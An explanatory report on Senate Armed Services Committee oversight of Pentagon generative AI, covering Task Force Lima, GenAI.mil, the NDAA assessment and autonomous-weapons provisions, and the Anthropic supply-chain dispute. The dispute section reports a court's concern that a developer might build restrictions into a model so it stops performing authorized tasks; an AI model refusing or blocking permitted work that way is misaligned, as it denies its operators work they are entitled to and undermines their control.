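# Senate Armed Services Committee oversight of generative AI in the US Department of Defense, from Task Force Lima onward

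## The committee, the annual defense bill and the tools of oversight

The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) oversees the US Department of Defense and writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. In August 2023 the department set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. The department has since begun using the technology widely, and the committee has tried to steer that change mainly through the annual bill. Since September 2025 the department has had a secondary name, the Department of War, under an executive order cited in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

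### The technology and the office in charge of it

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Most of the Pentagon's interest has been in large language models (LLMs), which work with text. Developers train an LLM to predict the next fragment of a passage, using an enormous collection of writing and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training makes the model follow instructions. It still produces text one fragment at a time, by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next and adding it. The output is fluent whether or not it is true, and whatever a military user types goes to the computer that runs the model, wherever that computer is.

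An AI agent is software that uses such a model to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. While a chatbot can draft a message asking for spare parts, an agent can check the inventory, place the order and update the records. It can do this because a program feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then selects the next one. An agent therefore acts on the model's mistakes, often before a person has read the output.

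The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which has operated since June 2022, leads the Pentagon's work on AI. Its head at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

### Four ways to oversee a department

Oversight covers several activities that differ considerably in force. The committee can seek to require the department to act or provide information, or to restrict what the department does, normally through the defense bill. It can also make inquiries on its own authority.

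To require an action, the committee drafts a clause ordering the secretary of defense to write a standard, create a post or run a program, usually by a deadline. Its fiscal 2027 bill, for example, would create a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Such a clause binds the department only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Courts are unlikely to hear a complaint that a Pentagon strategy was late or lacked detail, so the practical sanction is whatever Congress writes into the next year's bill.

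Requirements for information are the most common kind. The same summary lists dozens, including quarterly reports on drone flights over military installations and a briefing on the department's plans to expand its use of AI. A statutory reporting requirement is legally binding, but it obliges the department only to describe what it is doing. Outsiders can compare an unclassified written report with later events, while a briefing may leave no public record.

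Restrictions are the strongest of these tools. Some are outright bans, such as the provision in the committee's fiscal 2027 bill that would prohibit spending to remove the Army's stored equipment from Europe. A conditional ban lifts once an official meets a test. The committee has proposed, for example, to bar troop cuts in Korea until the secretary certifies that they serve the national interest. A funding limit withholds money until the department does something, such as delivering a report. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon provided, among other things, unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. Officials may not lawfully spend money that a statute withholds, so a funding limit has a more immediate effect than a reporting deadline.

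Inquiry includes hearings, letters and questions to nominees. It is the quickest tool because it needs no vote of either chamber, but also the weakest because testimony commits nobody to a policy. The committee can subpoena a reluctant witness. It has more leverage over people awaiting confirmation, because senior civilian posts at the Pentagon require the Senate's consent and the committee questions the candidates first. A nominee's assurances are not binding, though senators can quote them back later.

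#### Statute and report language

When the committee sends its bill to the full Senate, it files a report explaining the text. The report also gives the department instructions, which the Congressional Research Service calls "directive report language". Neither chamber votes on these instructions as law, and the president does not sign them. The department usually complies anyway, because the same senators will write next year's bill and vote on the department's nominees.

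Report language has one advantage over statute, because a directive in the committee's report reaches the department when the committee files the report, whereas a clause in its bill can be dropped in negotiations with the House. The public summary mixes the two, so an entry that reads "Directs a briefing" may refer to the report rather than the bill.

#### Authorization and appropriation

The NDAA authorizes spending, but a separate appropriations act provides the money. The operative phrase in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is "the following sums are appropriated". For example, SASC's fiscal 2027 bill authorizes a 3.6 percent military pay raise, and the Appropriations Committee sets aside $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, enough to fund that raise in full, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*.

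The two tracks need not agree or move at the same pace. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four committees that mark up the defense budget had done so by August. The Senate appropriators' draft dates from November. SASC authorized the president's request of roughly $1.15 trillion, but Todd Harrison, a budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance of Congress approving that request at "zero", according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). SASC can likewise authorize an AI program that receives no money.

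### From markup to signature: the fiscal 2027 bill

The cycle begins with the president's budget request, which went to Congress on April 3, 2026. Each chamber's armed services committee then holds a markup, a session in which members amend and approve their proposed version of the bill.

The House went first, on May 26, when Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the chair and the senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee, released draft text. On June 4 the committee marked up the bill, H.R. 8800, and approved it 44–12. Much of this process was public, and the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* includes the chairman's draft, seven subcommittee drafts, an amendment tracker and video of the markup.

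SASC works mostly in closed session. Its seven subcommittees met on June 8 and 9, and only the personnel subcommittee met in public. The full committee deliberated in closed session and approved the bill 18–9 on June 10, a wider split than the previous year's 26–1 vote. On June 15 it reported the bill to the Senate as S. 4784, with Senate Report 119-127. Outsiders can read what the committee decided about AI but cannot watch senators debate it or see which ideas failed.

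The bill met opposition on the House floor that had little to do with defense. House leaders proposed debate terms that would have allowed 312 amendments and attached a voter-eligibility bill to the text sent to the Senate. The House rejected those terms on June 30, 198–224, then passed H.R. 8800 in July, 216–212. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune moved on June 24 to take up S. 4784, but the full Senate seems not to have passed its own version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' positions in mid-October using the bill passed by the full House and the one approved by SASC.

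*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration between the Pentagon and Congress.

The two chambers then negotiate a single compromise text, either in a formal conference committee, as they did for fiscal 2024, or through private talks among the leaders of the two armed services committees, as they did in the following two years. Congress often puts the agreed text into another bill. For fiscal 2026 the House put it into S. 1071, originally a measure about a veterans' cemetery, and Senate Democrats' *Schedule for Tuesday, December 16, 2025* (2025) shows the Senate considering whether to accept that House amendment. Negotiators can drop, narrow or add provisions at this stage with no public record of why.

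By December 7, 2026, the fiscal 2027 NDAA had stalled before final passage. Thune had said on December 3 that the bill had "come together" and needed only a legislative vehicle, and he began moving a shell bill to carry it along with stopgap government funding and a farm bill. Senators expected to release the text as early as December 7, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). House Republican leaders wanted to pass the stopgap by itself and take up the defense bill a week later. On the evening of December 7, the Senate canceled its planned procedural vote. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that lawmakers were "nearing a deal" on the NDAA, though a dispute over money for the war with Iran complicated the wider package.

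The bill was not law, and everything in it about AI remained a House or Senate committee proposal. Enactment is still likely, because Congress has passed an NDAA 65 years in a row. Delays are also normal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act has become law an average of 45 days after the start of the fiscal year on October 1 since fiscal 1977. The last three acts all came later than that. But any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will die, and a House under Democratic control would have to start again.

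### The April 2023 hearing

SASC's interest in AI predates ChatGPT. The committee backed the creation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the fiscal 2019 defense act, and Congress wrote the expert commission's recommendations into several later defense bills. Its cybersecurity subcommittee had also taken testimony on AI in cyberspace operations, according to an earlier committee transcript. The same subcommittee held an early public discussion of generative AI on April 19, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

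Joe Manchin, then a Democrat from West Virginia, chaired the hearing, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Manchin said the "seeming overnight success" of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had reinforced the senators' instinct that AI would be a game changer. He wanted the department to adopt commercial tools faster, but in versions that were more secure and better understood than those companies sell to the public. He also praised the progress of the CDAO, which was not yet a year old.

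In spring 2023, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told the senators that nobody could use a cutting-edge LLM on a secret or top-secret network. He called this "a massive market failure" that a tenth of a percent of the department's budget could fix. He recommended giving AI to military users as early as possible and improving it from there. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so Sankar had a commercial interest in this advice. His factual point, that the people with the most sensitive work had the least access, is separate from the advice.

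Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, worried more about theft and misuse. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported his warning that others could steal AI that Americans had built for harmless purposes and use it to do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's overview of the testimony, Matheny (2023) feared new cyber and biological weapons for which no reliable defense exists, quite possibly built with stolen American models. He proposed that defense contracts require AI developers to protect their models against theft, and cloud providers to check who their customers are before letting them train large models. He also asked for investment in general methods of testing AI systems for safety and security before deployment.

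The third witness, Josh Lospinoso of the cybersecurity company Shift5, mentioned ChatGPT as one of the technologies that had captured public attention and repeated the AI commission's 2021 warning that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Rounds asked all three witnesses about an open letter calling for a pause in the most advanced AI development. None supported a pause, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*.

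The session did not require the department to do anything, and no Pentagon official testified. The committee used it to prepare for the annual defense bill. Akin Gump's *Senate Armed Services Committee Holds Hearings on AI* (2023) noted that the senators asked the witnesses to send recommendations for legislation "as quickly as possible". The fiscal 2024 markup was about two months away.

### Four years of bills

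Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense bill on December 14, 2023, and Harris (2023) reported on its contents the same day in *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*. Three annual defense acts have become law since the hearing, and a fourth is pending.

| Fiscal year | Law or bill | Date | Attention to generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Public Law 118-31 | Signed December 22, 2023 | Generative AI appears by name, mostly as something to probe for flaws and to detect |
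| 2025 | Public Law 118-159 | Signed December 23, 2024 | Wider interest in AI computing, skills and routine uses, with generative AI as one strand |
| 2026 | Public Law 119-60 | Signed December 18, 2025 | AI models become a subject of regulation, with a model assessment team and a ban on certain foreign AI |
| 2027 | S. 4784 (Senate committee); H.R. 8800 (House) | Not enacted as of December 7, 2026 | The Senate committee proposes department-wide use of AI agents and security standards for them |

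## Adoption: Task Force Lima, its successor and the move to wide use

The department has adopted generative AI in three overlapping stages: study, pilots and department-wide use. Task Force Lima did most of the studying from August 2023 to December 2024, working out what the technology could do and what stood in its way. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell (AI RCC) then took charge of the pilots, in which units try a tool on real work with a limited number of people. Several units were already running pilots before Lima had finished its study. In December 2025, the department opened a platform called GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, so staff could use the tool without joining a trial.

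### Task Force Lima

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created the task force with a two-page memo dated August 10, 2023 (Department of Defense, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Task Force, Task Force Lima*, 2023). She put the CDAO in charge, and its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the group. According to DiNardo's *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* (2024), Radha Plumb, by then head of the CDAO, was leading the task force in July 2024.

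Hicks set five objectives:

1. Speed up promising generative AI projects.
2. Connect the department's scattered research efforts into one community.
3. Evaluate what the technology would require in doctrine, training, personnel, facilities and policy.
4. Educate staff and build a culture of responsible use.
5. Coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

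The task force was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor". It sent its lessons to a council on responsible AI, which referred larger questions to a group of senior officials under the deputy secretary. Lima was therefore an advisory body, and the memo gave it no budget.

Task Force Lima's final report was due in August 2024. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the three-page public version, describes many possible uses for generative AI but finds the department poorly set up to spread them. Units had begun pilots in both military operations and office work, but had trouble extending them to more people.

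Computing power was the most pressing shortage. An LLM uses specialized chips every time it answers a question, so the cost grows with the number of users, and a successful trial with a few hundred people does not show that the department could serve a million. Even the most advanced pilots lacked computing capacity. Talent was also scarce. Many pilots depended on a leader who happened to have deep technical knowledge and could work with commercial developers, an arrangement that is hard to repeat across a workforce of about 3 million.

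Procurement posed a different problem because the department had designed its buying rules for hardware. A contractor can deliver a truck and then maintain it, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the buyer has to test each new version. Lima found the same mismatch in the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. It also found that hallucinations and immature testing methods limited the tasks the technology was suitable for.

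The task force recommended more pilots, with better support. It wanted provisional security approvals for LLM services on the main commercial clouds, licenses for the most advanced models, and testing specialists inside the pilot teams. It advised the department to buy from industry where it could and reserve its own research for military problems that commercial products did not solve. To help the best pilots grow, the task force recommended simpler policies, wider training and more computing power, and urged the department to tell suppliers how much classified cloud capacity it expected to need.

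Lima also proposed to "sunset" the task force as an independent unit and divide its remaining work among permanent offices, a reasonable step for a temporary group whose main product was a report. However, the CDAO kept the lead on all eight follow-up efforts listed in the summary, from a procurement strategy to faster security approvals, with other offices in support.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

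Plumb announced the AI RCC on December 11, 2024. The cell partnered with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that specializes in buying commercial technology quickly. A company could answer the unit's standing call for proposals with a short brief on its product, or submit a pitch video to a CDAO marketplace. Both routes were a response to Lima's complaint about hardware-style procurement.

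The cell started with $100 million from the fiscal 2024 and 2025 budgets. According to Defense Daily's *CDAO Creates Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the money was for pilots, experiments with users, awards to small businesses and a secure digital "sandbox" for developing the pilots. The sum is small for a department with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it suits an organization meant to run trials better than one meant to equip the force.

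Lima had identified 15 areas of use, and the cell adopted them as its priorities. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* divides them into two groups:

| Warfighting | Enterprise management |
|---|---|
| Command and control, and decision support | Financial systems |
| Operational planning | Human resources |
| Logistics | Enterprise logistics and supply chain |
| Weapons development and testing | Health care information |
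| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Legal analysis and compliance |
| Intelligence | Procurement |
| Information operations | Software development and cybersecurity |
| Cyber operations | |

The same small organization was to run pilots with very different stakes, from draft personnel forms, where an error is a nuisance, to operational plans, where an error could kill people.

In July 2025 the CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, including AI agents, for military and administrative tasks. The department could spend up to $200 million under each agreement but was not committed to spending it. The combined maximum of $800 million was eight times the AI RCC's starting budget.

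The cell still exists, though it is less prominent. It reported directly to the head of the CDAO when it was created, according to DefenseScoop, but the CDAO's move down a level in August 2025 left the cell further from the top of the department. GovCon Wire (2026) named Jonathan Elliott as its director in March 2026, and in July the CDAO's website still described the cell as the leader of the department's work on advanced AI. The CDAO has since set up another team, the GenAI.mil Task Force, to help units use the platform in their routine work. The task force's early customers included the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

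### GenAI.mil and department-wide use

The War Department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. Gemini was the platform's only major chatbot for almost nine months. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was added after months of security testing and is approved for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access to the platform, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

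Use grew quickly. The CDAO lists among its 2026 milestones the first million users, who entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each. By the start of July, the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The latest figure, reported in September, is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If that is right, about two-thirds of the people with access used it that week.

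All of these numbers come from the department, and they may not measure the same thing, since the earlier ones look like running totals and the last is a weekly count. They also don't measure how much work the tool does. Officials put the number of "power users" at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), so most people who have tried the platform probably use it lightly.

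Pentagon officials have spoken proudly of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). This could be harmless if a knowledgeable official checks each draft, and many of the reports Congress demands are routine. But required reports are also among SASC's main sources of information about the department, including how well its AI works, so a confidently stated error in one could mislead the committee that is supposed to catch such errors.

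### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memo on January 9, 2026. It named seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, two efforts to build AI agents and a drone program called Swarm Forge. It also called for the department to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made speed the goal, departing from Lima's recommendation of careful pilots followed by expansion.

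The memo also instructed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which means a vendor may not forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic's terms forbade some lawful uses. The company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's account of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

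Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that existing law did not anticipate this kind of surveillance.

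The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company having a say in military decisions. In its view, Congress and the courts set the limits, and a supplier should not be able to add its own or interpret them during an operation.

The department said it did not want to do the things Anthropic wanted to prohibit, but someone would still have to decide unclear cases, such as whether searching purchased location data amounts to mass surveillance, or how much human involvement makes a weapon less than fully autonomous. "Any lawful use" leaves those decisions to the government, while Anthropic's clauses would have given the company grounds to object.

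On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The measures also bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations, and the courts disagreed.

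In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Because a developer trains its model and supplies the updates, it could in principle build in a restriction that the customer had refused to accept in the contract.

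For now, the Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude under the designation that survived. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

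### What the committee asked for

The department created Task Force Lima and the AI RCC on its own authority, and SASC had little chance to shape either because of its calendar. The committee had completed its fiscal 2024 markup before Hicks signed the Lima memo, and Plumb announced the AI RCC in the same month that the fiscal 2025 act became law. The main adoption provisions since then, one enacted and four proposed, name neither body. They deal with GenAI.mil and the problems Lima described.

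#### The sandbox task force

SASC's version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill called for teams dedicated to testing and experimenting with AI, according to *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025). The enacted provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (U.S. Congress, 2025), ordered the secretary to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by April 1, 2026. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where people can try AI tools, or build and train models, without affecting the systems the military relies on. The law requires that both beginners and experts be able to use the sandboxes.

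The head of the CDAO chairs the task force. Its members include the chief AI and information officers of the military departments and of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The task force is to list existing sandboxes, match them to users' needs, buy licenses jointly and, where possible, shorten security approvals. It was required to brief Congress by August 1, 2026, and will end on January 1, 2030.

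The AI RCC's first budget had already included a sandbox. Congress added an obligation to coordinate, because each service could otherwise build and approve its own version. The timing was awkward because, by the date of the required briefing, GenAI.mil had about 1.7 million users and much of the experimenting was taking place on a live platform.

#### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which is not yet law, would go considerably further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the bill as "largely supportive" of the Pentagon's plans to expand generative AI and agents. The four main provisions on adoption fit that description, as they would push the department to spread the technology in a more orderly way and tell Congress more about it.

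Section 1646 would require the CDAO to offer more models on GenAI.mil, including tools for translation, coding and data analysis, and to remove obstacles for small businesses. A four-year strategy, with annual goals for large and small suppliers, would be due by September 15, 2027. The CDAO would also brief Congress each year on the models it planned to add or remove over the next 24 months, and would have 30 days to explain any change to that plan. The committee would therefore learn regularly which companies gain or lose a place on the platform. These reporting requirements would not cover an order to remove a company's products from other military systems, which was a large part of the action against Anthropic.

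Section 1637 applies to purchases of AI models and applications, cloud services, data infrastructure and advanced computing. It would require competition for every such purchase and extend the rule to the subcontractors that suppliers choose. The department would have to favor technology that works with several vendors' products, unless that was infeasible or a substantial danger to national security. It would also have to make sure it could move its data and software from one supplier to another without unreasonable cost. Starting in January 2028, the department would publish an annual report on market concentration in AI.

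The case for section 1637 is fairly strong. Once staff have built their routines around one company's model, that company can raise its prices or dictate terms, and the Anthropic dispute showed how suddenly the department may want to change suppliers. However, Lima found that slow procurement was already holding back adoption, and a separate competition for each purchase, repeated at the subcontractor level, could slow procurement further. The section also does not settle how far a vendor may restrict the military's use of its model, which was the central question in the Anthropic case. Other parts of the committee's bill would set rules for human oversight of the use of force, which would settle some of that question by statute instead of by contract.

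To address the shortage of computing power, section 1644 would have the CDAO build a single forecast of the department's demand for AI, using measures such as the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), the load on its computers and the time users wait for an answer. The Pentagon's independent cost-analysis office would get direct access to the underlying data so it could check the CDAO's estimates when preparing the budget. A first briefing would be due by September 15, 2027, almost three years after Lima urged the department to signal its needs to suppliers. In the meantime, the department opened a service to 3 million people. Section 1643 would also replace the loose user counts with defined ones, including daily users and how often people return within 30 days.

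Section 1641 would have the CDAO establish a common system through which any part of the department could find, share and run AI agents. The system would center on a registry of approved agents, somewhat like an app store. The CDAO would set rules on who may publish or modify an agent, track how much each one is used, charge the costs to the offices that use it, and manage each agent from development and testing to retirement. The agents would need to work with one another and connect to the department's data across networks and classification levels. A neighboring section would require security standards for them.

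A registry could spare a unit from building an agent that another unit already has, and it would give the department a list of what is running on its networks. It would also spread mistakes further, because hundreds of offices could end up using a flawed agent that one office wrote for itself. The bill would require evaluation before and after deployment to limit that danger. The department would have to give Congress a roadmap and a briefing by January 15, 2028, but the section sets no date for the system. None of the four provisions withholds money if the department is late.

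## Reliability: deciding when a model can be trusted with a task

A model is reliable for a task if it performs well enough under the actual conditions of use for people to act on its output. The same model can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another. An LLM that gets a detail wrong in one summary out of fifty may be a good tool for an officer who has read the original documents and will notice the mistake, but it is a worse tool for an officer who reads the summaries instead of the documents.

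A high average accuracy can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a model translates 1,000 messages, 50 of them in an unusual dialect, and gets 40 wrong, all in that dialect. The model is 96 percent accurate overall but only 20 percent accurate on the dialect. Small error rates also compound when an agent performs a task with many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes the whole task correctly only about 82 percent of the time.

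Reliability is also different from security against attack. A model can hallucinate without enemy interference. Tampering can make a reliable model unreliable, but tests on ordinary tasks may not reveal the change.

### Task Force Lima's warning

Besides hallucinations and immature testing methods, Task Force Lima listed poor explainability, which means it is hard to establish why a model gave a particular answer. Such limits on generative AI "condition its deployment", in the words of the CDAO's summary, and they make one another worse. Nobody can reliably predict an LLM's answer to a new question by inspecting its internal numbers, the way an engineer can use physics to predict how a bridge will behave under untested loads. Testers therefore have to try many questions and hope that they resemble the ones users will ask. A model can also answer the same question differently on different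 occasions.

The task force concluded that leaders should use generative AI only for suitable work, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake. It also expected the technology to improve, and noted that commercial developers were already reducing hallucinations. This advice was sensible, but the task force did not say who would decide whether a model suited a task, or on what evidence. The usage figures for GenAI.mil do not show how often the platform's output misleads people.

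### The assessment law

Congress addressed the question in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act. The idea was in SASC's version of the bill in July 2025. Maher reported then that the head of the CDAO would have to establish a cross-functional team, which draws staff from several parts of the department to work on one problem.

The enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025), requires the team to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, and guidelines for models it is considering. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, ethical principles, security and how long an assessment stays valid. It must also let the department reuse assessments by other federal agencies, which could save much repeated work.

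The team has to match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the "ultimate use". This is close to Lima's view of reliability. A model might need only a light check before drafting travel orders, but the same model would need a much stricter one before summarizing intelligence for a strike.

The law sets these deadlines:

- **June 1, 2026:** establish the team.
- **January 1, 2027:** name "functional leads", the organizations with the expertise to set standards in particular fields. The CDAO itself leads on business systems.
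- **June 1, 2027:** finish the framework and the rules for governing models.
- **January 1, 2028:** finish assessing all major AI systems.

The team will end on December 31, 2030, after the secretary has chosen another office to take over its duties.

It is unclear whether the department set up the team on time. The law requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but not to announce it publicly. It does not require a briefing if the department misses a deadline, so SASC would have to notice that none had arrived and ask.

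The team's membership is another weakness. Its head is the chief of the CDAO, whose office runs GenAI.mil and has reason to want more people to use it. The law lists technology, research and purchasing officials as members, but not the director of operational test and evaluation, who independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The secretary has the authority to add the director and probably should.

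#### Two hundred war planners

The January 2028 deadline applies only to a "major" AI system, which must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must have at least 500 users in the department each year. And it must support military operations, training or planning, or the department's administrative functions. Systems still in research or testing do not count.

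A model that helped 200 planners prepare for a war in the Pacific would support military planning and probably meet the condition about serious harm. But it would have too few users, so the department would not have to assess it by 2028, or at all. A chatbot that helps 100,000 people write routine memos could easily qualify for assessment. The number of users is a poor guide to how much damage one error can do, though it is a reasonable guide to how many people will see the error.

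The team could still choose to apply its framework to the planners' model, since its general duties cover all models the department uses. Whether the model is assessed may also depend on what counts as one system. If the planners reach it through GenAI.mil, the department could count the platform's 2 million users and assess the platform as a whole, although testing it on office work would be weak evidence of how well the model handles war plans.

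In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make a similar criticism. They point out that only a few people may have access to some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles. They suggest that Congress ask how the department plans to assess such systems and, if necessary, require standards for them in a later act.

#### A slow schedule

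The same commentary argues that the timetable is too slow. The framework is due almost a year and a half after the act became law, and the first required assessments are due seven months after that, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for Pentagon program managers, discusses the act's assessment requirements alongside Hegseth's 30-day goal for new models. Managers now have to satisfy both. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, added to the time pressure by giving Hegseth 120 days to revise purchasing procedures so the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the framework is due.

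Basumallik and colleagues also note that the act sets no minimum level of performance and leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They accept some of the reasons for this. A pass mark written into law in 2025 could be trivial to meet by 2027 or measure something that no longer matters, and Congress would need to pass another act to change it.

That is a good reason to leave out fixed scores, but it does not justify the slow schedule. Congress could have required a basic interim test before any model went into wide use and let the team design the test. Under the current schedule, the department can replace a model several times before it has to finish its first round of assessments.

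### Planning for more advanced AI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the secretary to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, up to artificial general intelligence. The section does not define that term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee must also consider how commanders can keep control of their missions when they use such systems, and how people could override the systems.

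Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The assessment law does not require publication.

The steering committee has senior members but no staff or budget. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might hold three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who may write an acceptable report but put off the hard disagreements. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee, though the law does not require the department to announce this. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on SASC, wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the group. The committee will continue until the end of 2027 but has nothing due to Congress after the January report,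 so more letters like Banks's may be the main way to keep it working.

### Weapons and human judgment

Errors matter most when AI helps to decide whom to kill. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Under an interpretation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, a commander could study the area, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

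Congress has used recent defense acts to learn how the department applies this policy. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing, with its reasons, within 30 days of a waiver. The department can still rewrite the directive under all of these laws.

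#### The Senate's proposed rules

Section 1647 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would put many of the rules into permanent law. It would require reviews before development and before fielding, and testing throughout a system's life. Operators would have to be able to shut down a system that behaved unexpectedly. The section would apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, for example by confirming that a target is valid or calculating how to strike it.

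There is no minimum number of users, so section 1647 would cover some of the small, dangerous systems that the 2026 law leaves out:

| Example | Mandatory assessment under section 1533 (law) | Covered by section 1647 (Senate committee proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that 100,000 staff use for memos | Yes, if its compromise would do serious harm | No |
| Planning model with 200 users | No | Only if it supports lethal targeting |
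| Target-validation tool with 50 users | No | Yes |

The planners' model could still fall outside both. If a campaign plan misjudges an enemy's fuel supplies, many people could die even though the model never selected a target.

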